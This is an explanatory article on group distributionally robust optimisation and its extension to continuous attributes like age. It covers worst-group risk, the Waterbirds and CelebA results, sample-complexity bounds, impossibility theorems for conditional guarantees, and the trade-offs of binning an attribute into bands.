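# Group distributionally robust optimisation with infinitely many groups

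## How does group distributionally robust optimisation work when the groups can be listed?

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, trains a machine-learning model to do as well as possible on the group where it does worst. Ordinary training lowers the average error, so a model can have an excellent average and still do badly on a small group. Researchers use group DRO in work on fairness, where the groups are often demographic, and on robustness, where the mix of cases a model is used on may differ from the mix in its training data. The standard method starts from a finite list of groups. Age, income and many other attributes vary continuously and so give infinitely many groups, for which "the worst group" has no settled meaning. The choice of a replacement depends on which parts of the standard method need a finite list.

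A loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's prediction is on one example. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the usual training procedure, chooses the model's parameters θ to minimise the average loss over all training examples. An attribute is a variable that sorts the examples into groups, such as a patient's sex or the hospital that took a scan, and it may or may not be an input to the model. A group's risk is the average loss over its examples, and the worst-group risk is the largest of these group risks.

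Suppose that a hundred people fall into two groups. The value to predict is 0 for the ninety people in group 1 and 1 for the ten in group 2, and the model must output the same number θ for everyone. With squared error as the loss, the risk is θ² in group 1 and (1 − θ)² in group 2. ERM minimises 0.9θ² + 0.1(1 − θ)², which gives θ = 0.1. The average loss is then 0.09, but the loss is 0.01 for the majority and 0.81 for the minority. Minimising the larger of the two risks instead gives θ = 0.5. Both groups then have a loss of 0.25, so the overall average nearly triples. A richer model that could tell the groups apart would not have to trade one group's loss against the other's, which matters a good deal for neural networks.

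### Groups built from a label and a background

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) made group DRO work on large neural networks and introduced its best-known test case, the Waterbirds dataset. The images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. The background is therefore a spurious attribute, meaning a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not reliably predict it later.

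The Waterbirds dataset has two labels and two backgrounds, which give four groups. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 belong to the smallest group, waterbirds on land. A network that relies mainly on the background will classify most images correctly but fail on these. Standard ERM reached 97.3% average test accuracy and 60.0% on the worst group. Group DRO requires a group label for every training image, but the trained model doesn't need one to classify new images.

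### The objective as a game

With m groups and risks R₁(θ), …, Rₘ(θ), the objective is

min over θ of max { R₁(θ), …, Rₘ(θ) }.

The maximum is awkward to optimise directly, since it jumps from one group to another as θ changes. An equivalent form replaces it with a weighted sum:

min over θ of max over q of q₁R₁(θ) + … + qₘRₘ(θ).

Here q is a vector of m nonnegative weights that add up to 1, and the simplex is the set of all such vectors. The two forms agree because a weighted sum is largest when all the weight is on the largest term. In the example above, at θ = 0.1, equal weights give a weighted sum of 0.41, and full weight on the minority gives 0.81, the worst-group risk.

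Each q in the weighted form describes a population that mixes the same m groups in different proportions, so a model with a low worst-group risk has a low average loss under every such mixture. This guarantee does not cover changes in the make-up of a group.

Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries*, treat the problem as a two-player game, as most of the theory does: one player picks θ to make the weighted sum small, the other picks q to make it large. Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm alternates between the two. It starts with some θ and, say, equal weights, and then repeats four steps:

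1. Pick one of the m groups uniformly at random and draw a training example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by the exponential of the example's loss times a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Move θ a small step in the direction that lowers the example's loss, with the step scaled by the group's new weight.

In the two-group example, training starts from the ERM solution θ = 0.1, with a weight of 0.5 on each group and step sizes of 1 for the weights and 0.1 for the model. If the first draw comes from the minority, its loss is 0.81, so its weight becomes 0.5 × e^0.81 = 1.124, or 0.692 after renormalising, and the majority's weight falls to 0.308. The slope of the loss is −1.8, so θ rises by 0.1 × 0.692 × 1.8, to 0.225. If the second draw comes from the majority, its loss is now 0.050, so its weight rises only slightly, to 0.319. The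 slope is 0.449, so θ falls by 0.1 × 0.319 × 0.449, to 0.210, which is still more than double its starting value. If θ later passes 0.5, the majority has the larger loss and weight starts to shift back towards it. Because the weights and θ can move back and forth in this way, the convergence guarantee applies to the average of θ over all rounds. It also assumes a convex loss, which has no false minima, and neural networks do not have convex losses.

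An earlier version of the algorithm trained on whichever group had the highest average loss at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings, so they introduced the gradual update of q. This adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data.

For convex losses, some set of weights fixed in advance gives the same model as group DRO (equal weights, in the two-group example), but finding it amounts to solving the original problem. For non-convex losses, there may be no such weights. The usual guess is to weight each group by the inverse of its frequency. This came close to group DRO on Waterbirds, but it did worse than ERM on both average and worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence contradicts another.

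### Networks that fit everything

In the toy example, no single number suits both groups, so there is a trade-off between their risks. A large neural network can often remove this trade-off by fitting every training example. All the group risks on the training data are then near zero, as is any weighted average of them, so the ERM solution already minimises the group DRO objective. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on all three of their main datasets, where ERM and group DRO with default settings both classified even the worst group almost perfectly in training but poorly in testing. The networks failed to generalise, since a network can memorise 56 waterbirds on land without learning to recognise new ones.

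The remedy was to stop the network from fitting all the training data, either with a much stronger penalty on large parameters (ten thousand times the default on Waterbirds) or by ending training early. The worst-group test accuracies then differed sharply. CelebA, in the table, is a set of celebrity faces. The task is to recognise blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender.

| Regularisation | Dataset | ERM | Group DRO |
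|---|---|---|---|
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% |

ERM reached 60.0% accuracy on the Waterbirds minority without regularisation, and did worse with it. When the network has to make some training errors, ERM puts them where they raise the average loss least. Group DRO distributes the errors differently, which lowers average accuracy by one to three points under early stopping.

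Even with the strong penalty, small groups generalise less well than large ones. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and testing for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term C/√nᵢ to each group's training loss, where nᵢ is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. The term is larger for smaller groups, so training gives them more weight. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by a further 5.9 points.

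The design of the test made these results somewhat easier to achieve. The researchers tuned their settings on the Waterbirds validation set, where waterbirds and landbirds are each split equally between the two backgrounds, and they warn that tuning would be noisier on a skewed set. Group DRO still performs well as a baseline. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, a paper from October 2026, lists it at 90.6% worst-group and 92.7% average accuracy on Waterbirds.

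### Where the finite list enters

The algorithm first draws an example from a chosen group, so that group must contain at least one. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) includes this condition in its definition, which divides the data into given, nonempty groups and defines each group's risk as the average loss over its members. In practice a group needs more than a few examples, because the average of a few losses is a poor estimate of the group's true risk, and a flexible network can drive that average to zero by memorising the examples.

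Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that group DRO can improve worst-group accuracy when groups are very small, but not reliably. In most of their image datasets, each minority group had 8 training examples and 2 validation examples. They applied group DRO to networks already trained with ERM. On tissue images from two hospitals, worst-group accuracy rose from 9.2% to 53.9% in one version of the data and from 42.1% to 75.6% in another. On blond hair it barely changed, from 38.2% to 39.4% and from 40.6% to 43.0%. On smiling faces with an added watermark, it rose from 1.0% to 42.7% in one version and fell from 7.3% to 4.8% in the other. Delzer and Bender attribute much of this inconsistency to having only two validation examples per minority group, which makes choosing the best version of a model close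 to guesswork.

The algorithm also uses the list of groups to update its weights and to sample. The vector q has one entry per group, and the algorithm renormalises it by summing over all the entries. It also picks a group uniformly from the list, so each of the m groups comes up about once every m rounds. A longer list does not by itself prevent the method from working. In one experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the true spurious attribute with a related one (wearing lipstick) and added four irrelevant ones, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct list and 37.8% for ERM.

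The guarantees also depend on the number of groups, m, and the size of the smallest group. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues bound the error after T rounds in proportion to m√(log m / T), with other constants fixed. Under this bound, the number of samples needed to bring the error below ε grows roughly as m²/ε². Later work removed one factor of m. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán, 2024) gives the improved rate as (D²G² + m log m)/ε², where D measures the size of the parameter space and G how steeply the loss can change. A lower bound shows that no method can do much better in the worst case. Bai and colleagues reach the near-optimal m log m/ε² for any fixed number of samples per round from 1 to m. Ignoring constants and logarithms, each extra group requires roughly 400 more samples at ε = 0.05.

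For classification, the number of samples needed also depends on the richness of the model class, measured by its VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, give the established rate for m groups as (d + m)/ε², up to logarithms, or (d + m)/ε when some classifier in the class makes no errors. The number of groups is therefore added to the VC dimension rather than multiplied by it. They also prove that when labels are noisy but the noise is bounded, a term of order m/ε² is unavoidable unless the learner treats each group separately, even though a single group needs a number of samples that grows only as 1/ε. The term arises because the learner must in effect check whether the classifier is near its best on each group, and telling an error rate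 of 25% from one of 25% plus ε takes about 1/ε² samples per group.

Group distributionally robust optimisation can need fewer samples when only a few groups have high risk under any given model. Nguyen and colleagues consider problems in which, for every possible model, at most β groups have risks that exceed those of all the others by a margin λ. The term in 1/ε² then grows with β instead of m. A term proportional to m/λ² remains, because the algorithm has to sample every group to find out which ones have the higher risks.

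All these rates assume that the learner can request fresh examples from any group. With a fixed dataset, the size of the smallest group limits the guarantee. A bound in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) contains a term of order √(log m / n), where m is the number of groups and n is the size of the smallest training group, and a similar term for the validation data. The number of groups enters only through its logarithm, but dividing the same data among more groups also shrinks n, which raises the bound more than the logarithm does.

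Shen and colleagues also tested group DRO when the members of a group differ between training and testing. They trained on CelebA with only blond men without glasses in the minority group, then tested on blond men wearing glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.2%, compared with about 90% on the standard test. Reweighting the training groups cannot reproduce this shift, because the change is within a group.

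### From a list of groups to a curve

Some of the attributes in these experiments were continuous to begin with. The watermark that Delzer and Bender added to their faces has an opacity anywhere between 0 and 1, and they cut the range at 0.5 to obtain two groups. To describe such an attribute without cutting it, write A for the attribute and define the conditional risk

r(a) = the expected loss of the model among people whose attribute A equals a.

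For an attribute with a short list of values, r(a) is the group risk described earlier, with one number per group. Waterbirds defines its groups by both the attribute and the label, which would require a separate r for each label but no other change.

An attribute is continuous when no single value has positive probability. Exact age, measured as the time since birth, is continuous because only a range of ages can contain a positive share of the population. Age in completed years is not, since a positive share of the population is 43. When the attribute is continuous, the conditional risk as a function of a is a curve, called the risk curve. The average loss over everyone is still the average of r(A) over the population, just as it was 0.9 times one risk plus 0.1 times the other in the two-group example. The maximum is harder to extend to this case, because changing the curve at a single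 age can change its highest point without affecting anyone.

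## Why is there no well-defined worst group for a continuous attribute?

Replacing the list of groups with a risk curve breaks four parts of the standard method: the definition of the worst-group risk, its estimation from data, the training objective on a finite sample, and the adversary that shifts weight between groups. Fixing one may not fix the others. For example, assuming that the risk curve is continuous fixes the definition, but does not ensure that the worst age can be identified from a sample.

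### A single age has probability zero

Suppose r(a) = 0.1 at every age, and we then change one value so that r(47.3) = 1. The supremum (least upper bound) of the curve rises from 0.1 to 1. But the share of people aged exactly 47.3 is zero, so the average loss is still 0.1, both overall and within any range of ages, and with probability 1 a random sample contains nobody of that exact age. Both curves therefore describe the same model and the same distribution of data.

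It is tempting to reply that the risk at 47.3 must really be one or the other. For a group with positive probability, it would be. The group's risk is the part of the total expected loss that falls on its members, divided by the group's probability. At a single age this division is zero by zero. Probability theory therefore defines the conditional risk indirectly, as any function r for which

E[loss × 1{A ∈ B}] = E[r(A) × 1{A ∈ B}] for every set B of ages,

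where 1{A ∈ B} equals 1 for people whose age is in B and 0 for everyone else. Many functions pass this test, and any two of them agree except on a set of ages with probability zero. Mathematicians call these functions versions of r. An average is the same for every version, which is why ordinary training never meets the problem, but a supremum can differ from one version to the next.

Theorists usually build this restriction into their definitions. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) ask for guarantees at "almost all" values of the features, which allows failures on a set of probability zero. *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) avoids the issue by assuming a population of K groups, each with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, which rules out groups defined by exact age.

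One repair is to replace the supremum with the essential supremum, the smallest number c for which the probability that r(A) exceeds c is zero. It is 0.1 for both curves above. The essential supremum also equals the supremum of the average losses over all groups of ages with positive probability, however small. No such group can have an average loss above c, because the risk exceeds c with probability zero. For any number below c, the ages whose risk exceeds that number form a group with positive probability, and the average loss of that group exceeds the number too.

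The other repair is to assume that some version of r is continuous. If every interval within the age range contains a positive share of people, only one version can be continuous, because two continuous functions that differ at one age also differ throughout some interval around it. The supremum of the continuous version equals the essential supremum, and in the example the continuous version restores r(47.3) to 0.1. Continuity may not hold, however, because it depends on both the people and the model. A model that takes age as an input and applies a different rule from 65 onwards will usually have a jump in its risk curve at 65.

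There may be no worst group even when the worst-group risk is well defined. A continuous risk curve on a closed and bounded range, such as ages 18 to 90 inclusive, reaches its maximum, but a discontinuous one may not. For example, if r(a) = a/70 below age 70 and r(a) = 0.2 from 70 onwards, the essential supremum is 1, but no age has a risk of 1. For any age under 70, a slightly higher age has a greater risk.

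Fairness criteria that compare groups have a similar problem. Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *FAIRRET*, a framework for adding fairness penalties to training, point out that when age is the only sensitive attribute, there is no second group to compare with. The usual formula for a group's rate of positive decisions uses an indicator, which is 1 for members and 0 for others. They replace the indicator with the continuous value and compare the result with the overall rate. The two rates are equal whenever age and the decision have zero covariance, which is a much weaker condition than equal treatment at every age. If ages are spread symmetrically around 50, a model that approves 90% of people at 20 and at 80 but only 10% at 50 can satisfy this condition.

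### No sample can rule out a bad age

The essential supremum is a definite number, but without further assumptions no sample can give a useful upper bound on it. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and r is 0.1 everywhere except in a narrow age range containing 0.01% of people, all of whom have a loss of 1. The essential supremum is 1. One random draw misses the range with probability 0.9999, so 1,000 draws all miss it with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.905. In about nine out of ten such samples, the data look just as they would if the risk were 0.1 at every age.

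A larger sample of about 30,000 draws would have a 95% chance of including at least one person from this range. But even with a million draws, the probability of missing a narrower range that contains 0.00001% of people is again about 0.905.

This example extends to a proof. Suppose that a procedure takes n examples and returns an upper bound on the essential supremum, and that the bound is correct at least 95% of the time for any population. Consider one population with a risk of 0.1 at every age, and another that differs only in a range of ages with share s, where every loss is 1. For the second population, the procedure must return a bound of at least 1 with probability at least 0.95. Samples from the two populations can differ only if some draw falls in the range, which has probability at most ns. The procedure must therefore return at least 1 for the first population with probability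 at least 0.95 − ns. Since s can be arbitrarily small, that probability is at least 0.95 at any sample size, even though the risk is 0.1 at every age and a bound of 1 was known without any data.

Data can still give a lower bound on the essential supremum. If a few hundred people in their seventies have an average loss of 0.4, the essential supremum is at least 0.4, up to sampling error. Data can therefore refute the claim that a model does well at every age, but cannot establish it without an assumption about how expected loss varies with age.

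### What the impossibility theorems imply

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) uses the same kind of argument to prove a theorem about prediction intervals, which are ranges that should contain a person's outcome with a stated probability. In an example from Barber and colleagues, a doctor tells a patient to expect a fall in blood pressure of 10 to 15 mmHg. If such statements are right for 95% of patients, they could still be wrong for every patient under 25, provided they are right often enough for older patients to keep the overall rate at 95%. Conditional coverage rules this out by requiring the statements to be right 95% of the time at almost every value of the patient's features.

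By a theorem that goes back to Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014), a method that guarantees conditional coverage for every population must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every feature value that has probability zero. Every value of a continuous feature has probability zero, so the guarantee is not useful for such features. The intervals are uninformative even for the easiest population, so a method cannot keep the guarantee by giving wide intervals for erratic populations and narrow ones for smooth populations. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) still lists this among the fundamental limits of the field.

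Conditional coverage can be stated as a bound on worst-group risk. Suppose the loss is 1 when the interval misses the outcome and 0 when it contains it. As Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, 95% conditional coverage then means that the conditional risk is at most 0.05 almost everywhere, or equivalently that its essential supremum is at most 0.05.

Ignoring very small groups does not solve the problem on its own. Barber and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, 95% coverage within every subset that contains at least 10% of the population. An interval with 99.5% coverage overall meets this trivially: it misses 0.5% of people, and even if they all belonged to the same tenth of the population, the miss rate there would be 5%. They prove that no method can produce essentially shorter intervals than such trivial solutions. This is because the subset may have any shape. The hidden-range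 example does not apply here, since a sample of 1,000 will not miss a tenth of the population.

Two populations with the same age distribution show how this happens. In the first, every person has a 10% chance of a loss of 1 and otherwise has a loss of 0, so the risk is 0.1 at every age. In the second, the age range is divided into a billion slivers with equal shares of people. Everyone in a randomly chosen 10% of the slivers has a loss of 1, and everyone else has a loss of 0, so the conditional risk is 1 for a tenth of the population. In a sample of 1,000 people, the probability that at least two come from the same sliver is about 0.0005, and if no two do, the samples from both populations have the same distribution. No analysis of such a sample can therefore reliably tell an evenly spread risk from one concentrated on a tenth of the population. The second population is implausible because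 its risk switches between 0 and 1 more than a hundred million times over a human lifespan, but this judgement relies on prior knowledge about ageing, not on the sample.

Related theorems concern the whole conditional risk curve. The conditional risk is a conditional mean with the loss as the outcome, so results on confidence intervals for conditional means apply to it. For yes-or-no outcomes, Barber (2020) proved in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* that when no single feature value has positive probability, the width of such intervals has a lower limit that does not depend on the sample size. Medarametla and Candès (2021) found in *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* that estimating a conditional median is as hard as predicting a new individual's outcome. For a loss of 0 or 1 and a risk of 0.1 at every age, a bound in Angelopoulos and colleagues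 implies that a 95% confidence interval must have an average width of at least 0.171, however large the sample. Lee and Barber (2021) show in *Distribution-free inference for regression* that knowing the exact distribution of ages does not help, because the difficulty comes entirely from not knowing how losses behave at each age.

These results all concern guarantees that hold for every population. They imply that data alone cannot rule out that a model does badly at some age, but they do not imply that any given model does. It is still possible to estimate the average loss in groups fixed in advance, such as age bands, and guarantees that assume smoothness remain possible. Suppose the risk can change by at most L = 0.1 per year of age, where L is the Lipschitz constant. A rise from 0.1 to 1 and back must then span at least 18 years, and a sample of 1,000 is unlikely to miss all of those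 years unless they contain very few people.

The width of a confidence interval can shrink in proportion to n^(−1/3) for a curve with a known constant of this kind and a single attribute, according to the rates that Lee and Barber review. Making the interval ten times narrower therefore takes a thousand times as much data. The degree of smoothness has to come from outside the data, because no interval can achieve the best rate for each degree of smoothness and remain valid when that degree is unknown.

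Even when the curve is smooth, its peak is hard to estimate. Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen (2009), in *Intersection Bounds*, study the highest or lowest value of a conditional mean over a continuous variable. The highest point of an estimated curve tends to lie above the true maximum, since it is likely to fall where chance errors have pushed the estimate up. To correct for this when estimating a maximum, they lower the estimate at each point by a multiple of its standard error before taking the highest value. Even so, the result generally converges no faster than an estimate of the curve at a single point.

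### Training with one person per group

What happens if someone ignores all this and runs group DRO with every distinct age in the dataset as a group? Exact ages do not repeat in a sample, so each group has one member and its estimated risk is that person's loss. For n people, the objective becomes

min over θ of max { loss of person 1, …, loss of person n }.

Suppose a model's errors follow a standard normal distribution at every age, and the loss is the absolute error. The true conditional risk is then √(2/π), or about 0.80, at every age. If each person in a sample has a different exact age and is treated as a group of one, the estimated worst-group risk is the largest absolute error. This is typically near 4 in a sample of 10,000 people, five times the true value, and near 5 in a sample of a million. The estimate grows with the sample because it measures the extremes of the noise, which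 are unrelated to age.

How much this damages the trained model depends on the noise. Suppose the model must output the same number for everyone. To minimise the largest absolute error, it has to choose the midpoint between the smallest and largest outcomes, so only two of the 10,000 people determine the answer. With normal noise, the midpoint is typically about 0.2 from the centre, which raises the true risk only from 0.80 to about 0.82. The damage is much greater with skewed noise. If outcomes follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 at every age, the best output is the median, 0.69, which has a risk of 0.69. The midpoint of 10,000 outcomes is about 4.9 and has a risk of about 3.9, so training for the worst group makes every group's risk more than five times as high as it would be with the median.

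A flexible network might instead drive all 10,000 losses to zero by memorising the data, as it did with the 56 waterbirds on land. The size correction C/√nᵢ does not help, because with one person per group it adds the same constant to every loss. The theoretical guarantees also become uninformative. For 10,000 groups of one person, the √(log m / n) term in Shen and colleagues' bound is about 3 before any constants, which is too large to constrain losses between 0 and 1.

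Averaging several observations at the same attribute value would reduce the noise. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, analyse this approach for tasks in which several annotators can label the same item, but note that it is infeasible when no two individuals share the same feature values.

### Reweighting cannot reach a single age

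In the game form of group DRO, the adversary's best move is to put all the weight on the worst group. For a continuous attribute, the vector of weights becomes a probability measure Q over ages, and the objective becomes

min over θ of sup over Q of ∫ r(a) dQ(a).

Putting all the weight on one group now means choosing a point mass, a measure that gives probability 1 to a single age. Its value in the game is r at that age, which depends on the version of r. If r is continuous on a closed and bounded range, the value is definite and a point mass at the peak of r is a best move for the adversary. But no reweighting of the population can produce a point mass, because reweighting multiplies the share of people at each age by some factor, and the share at any exact age is zero.

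Narrow ranges around the peak can come close. Let ages be spread evenly from 18 to 90, and let the risk peak at 0.6 at age 70 and fall by 0.01 per year on either side. With 10,000 people in the sample, the adversary's options look like this:

| Range of ages | Average risk | Weight on each person | People in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 to 75 | 0.575 | 7.2 | about 1,390 |
| 69 to 71 | 0.595 | 36 | about 280 |
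| 69.9 to 70.1 | 0.5995 | 360 | about 28 |

As the range narrows, its average risk approaches 0.6 but never reaches it, while the weights grow without limit and the share of people in the range shrinks to zero. In general, the supremum of the average risk over all reweightings is the essential supremum of the risk. A reweighting attains it only if the people with that risk make up a positive share of the population, as they would if the curve had a flat top.

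The same obstacle appears in the convergence theory. The usual bounds for m groups contain a log m term, which comes from the relative entropy between equal weights on all m groups and full weight on one. This measures how far the adversary may have to move. When the population is spread over a continuum, the relative entropy between it and a point mass is infinite. For a range containing a share s of the population, it is log(1/s), which is only about 3 when s is 5%. Duchi and colleagues exclude point masses by letting the adversary choose only subpopulations that make up at least a given share α of the population, so no weight can exceed 1/α.

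### Infinite cases that behave differently

This problem does not arise for every attribute loosely called continuous, or for every infinite collection of groups. Ages in whole years take finitely many values, so a worst group exists, and the only problem is that some groups are small. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) handles this in the Adult census dataset by merging ages from 17 to 80 into six bands, partly so that each has enough examples. For losses between 0 and 1, a standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of ±0.43 for an age with 10 people and ±0.043 for one with 1,000. A claim about the worst of all 64 ages requires every interval to hold at once, which widens these two to about ±0.63 and ±0.063.

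Recording an attribute more finely brings it gradually closer to the continuous case. Lee and Barber find that the effect depends on how the number of values needed to cover most of the population compares with n², the square of the sample size. Well above n², hardly any value appears twice in the sample, and the attribute behaves as if it were continuous. With 1,000 people, the threshold is a million values. An 80-year range contains about 29,000 ages in days, well below the threshold, and about 2.5 billion in seconds, well above it. Below the threshold, narrow intervals for the conditional risk become possible even if most values never appear in the sample. The guarantee for these intervals is an average over people, so it does not bound the risk at the worst value.

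Some attributes have infinitely many values that each have positive probability. Suppose that half of all patients have had no earlier hospital visits, a quarter have had one, an eighth have had two, and so on. Each group's risk is then well defined, and so is the supremum, but there may be no worst group, because the risk could keep rising with the number of visits. It is also impossible to choose groups uniformly from an infinite list. Rare groups can still be absent from the data, since a random sample of 1,000 patients has a 0.89 probability of including nobody with 13 or more visits. An attribute can also be of mixed type. For example, many people may have an income of exactly zero, which makes them an ordinary group, while positive incomes form a continuum.

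A group can also be a range of values, such as an age interval. Infinitely many age intervals contain at least 5% of the population, but each has a well-defined average loss.

| Groups | Is each group's risk definite? | Is there a worst group? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages in whole years | Yes | Yes | Some groups have few examples |
| Infinitely many values, each with positive probability | Yes | Not always | The rarest groups do not appear in the sample |
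| Exact values of a continuous attribute | Only with an assumption such as continuity | Yes, if the curve is continuous on a closed, bounded range | At most one example per group |
| All sets of ages with positive probability | Yes | Not always | No useful upper bound from data alone |
| Age intervals with at least 5% of people, within a bounded range | Yes | Yes | Ordinary sampling error |

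## What does cutting the attribute into bands hide or distort?

The most common way to handle a continuous attribute is to cut it into bands, such as ages 60 to 69, and treat each band as a group. This gives group DRO the finite list of groups it needs, and the worst band then stands in for the worst age. The worst band can be misleading, because a wide band averages high-loss ages with low-loss ones and a narrow band contains so few people that chance affects its average.

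### Wide bands understate the peak

The average of r(A) within a band cannot exceed the highest value of r in it, so the worst band average never exceeds the supremum of the risk curve. How far it can fall short depends on how fast the curve changes. Suppose that r has Lipschitz constant L, that no band is wider than w, and that r peaks at age a*. Everyone in the same band as a* is within w years of it, so their conditional risk is at least r(a*) − Lw, and so is the average for that band. Therefore

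sup r − Lw ≤ worst band average ≤ sup r.

The shortfall comes close to Lw only when the peak is at one edge of its band and nearly everyone in the band is at the other. With ages spread evenly inside the band, it is at most Lw/2, or Lw/4 if the peak is in the middle. In the earlier example, the risk peaks at 0.6 at age 70 and falls by 0.01 per year on either side. Ten-year bands that meet at 70 average 0.55, while a band from 65 to 75 averages 0.575. Moving the cuts by five years therefore changes the worst band average even though the model is the same.

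If L is known, the inequality also gives an upper bound on the risk at every age, which data alone can't provide. For example, if L is 0.01 per year and the worst ten-year band has a true average of 0.55, no age has a risk above 0.65.

A risk curve with a jump has no finite L. Suppose ages are spread evenly from 20 to 90, and a model errs on 5% of people below 80 and 30% of people aged 80 and over. In a "60 and over" band, two-thirds of the people are below 80, so the average error rate is 13.3%, less than half the rate among the oldest. Ten-year bands starting at 20 show the full 30% because one cut happens to fall at 80.

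The 13.3% error rate also depends on the mix of ages in the band. If a clinic uses the same model and 60% of its patients over 60 are 80 or older, the band's error rate is 20%, even though the error rate at each age is the same. Group DRO's guarantee does not cover this kind of change, because it happens within a band.

### Narrow bands overstate it

Suppose that the true error rate is 10% at every age, and that a test set has 20 bands of 50 people each. Each band then has 5 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.1. Over repeated samples, the observed error rate averages 18.5% in the worst band and about 3% in the best. In about four samples out of ten, at least one band has an error rate of 20% or more. An analyst comparing the best and worst bands would therefore see an average gap of about 15 points, even though the true rates are equal.

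Merging the same 1,000 people into five bands of 200 lowers the expected worst rate to about 12.5%. But merging also hides real peaks in the rate, so the band width has to balance this error against false peaks caused by chance.

Let n people be spread evenly over an age range of D years. A band of width w then contains about nw/D of them, and there are K = D/w bands. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, implies that with probability 95% every band average is within

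√( D log(40K) / (2nw) )

of its true value. The worst observed band average therefore differs from the peak of the curve by at most Lw plus this amount. Wider bands increase the first term and reduce the second. The two are equal when

w = ( D log(40K) / (2nL²) )^(1/3),

which is of order n^(−1/3) up to logarithms. For a range of 70 years and L = 0.01 per year, the balance works out roughly as follows.

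| People in the sample | Balancing width | People per band | Size of each error term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.4 years | 180 | 0.124 |
| 10,000 | 6.0 years | 860 | 0.060 |
| 100,000 | 2.9 years | 4,100 | 0.029 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4 years | 20,000 | 0.014 |

The error shrinks at the same n^(−1/3) rate that Lee and Barber give for confidence intervals when the smoothness of the curve is known. These are worst-case figures, so the actual error will often be smaller. The calculation also needs a value for L. If L is 0.1 rather than 0.01, the bands should be about 4.6 times narrower, and the balanced error is about twice as large. Six-year bands chosen using the smaller value could then miss a peak by much more than the error given in the table.

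The trade-off gets worse with more attributes. With d attributes, each on a scale from 0 to 1 and cut at intervals of w, there are w^(−d) cells with about nw^d people in each. The sampling error is of order 1/√(nw^d), and balancing it against Lw gives a width of order n^(−1/(d+2)). Halving the error takes about 8 times as much data for one attribute, 16 times for two and 128 times for five. In *Fair Enough?*, a review of open problems in making algorithms fair, Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023) warn that crossing sensitive attributes increases the number of subgroups exponentially and quickly leaves too few people in each for reliable conclusions. Ten bands for each of four attributes make 10,000 cells, so a dataset of 10,000 people has on average one person per cell.

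### Where the cuts fall

Splitting a band in two can never lower the worst true average, because the average of the whole band lies between the averages of its parts. But using narrower bands with different cuts can lower it. Suppose the error rate is 30% between ages 50 and 60 and 5% at all other ages from 20 to 90. With seven ten-year bands, one band covers exactly 50 to 60, so the worst average is 30%. With ten seven-year bands, a cut at 55 splits the bad range, and the bands on either side each average 22.9%. Overlapping windows depend less on a single set of cuts.

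Bands can have equal widths or equal numbers of people. Equal numbers even out the sampling error but make the bands widest where people are scarce, which for age is often among the oldest. If 2% of a population is over 80 and each band contains 10% of it, people over 80 make up only a fifth of the top band. If their error rate is 30% and the rest of the band's is 5%, as before, the average for the band is 10%.

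Regoli and colleagues use age to show that this choice is partly social. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by age, but leaves open whether each year of age is a protected group or whether "under 30", "30 to 60" and "over 60" are enough. If broad classes are enough, the thresholds could come from quantiles of the data or from common sense about how people divide by age. Outcomes may look equal across the broad classes even when people aged 20 to 25 do much worse than people aged 60 to 65. Suppose a lender approves 40% of applicants aged 20 to 25, 80% of those aged 25 to 30, 80% of those aged 60 to 65 and 40% of those aged 65 to 70, with equal numbers in each range. The approval rate is 60% for both the under-30s and the over-60s, so comparing the broad classes misses the 40-point gap between applicants aged 20 to 25 and those aged 60 to 65.

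A model can also be fair at the threshold its developers chose but less fair at others. Raff, Sylvester and Mills (2018), in *Fair Forests*, trained decision trees to avoid splits that separate people by a protected attribute. They measured discrimination at an age threshold as the difference between the average predictions for people below it and people above it. They also introduced a "maximum discrimination" score, the largest such difference over all possible thresholds. They tested the method on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants whom earlier researchers had split into just two age groups, divided at 25.

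| Tree | Difference at age 25 | Largest difference at any age | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects age as two groups, cut at 25 | 0.0082 | 0.0216 | 69.9% |
| Protects age as a number | 0.0047 | 0.0054 | 69.6% |

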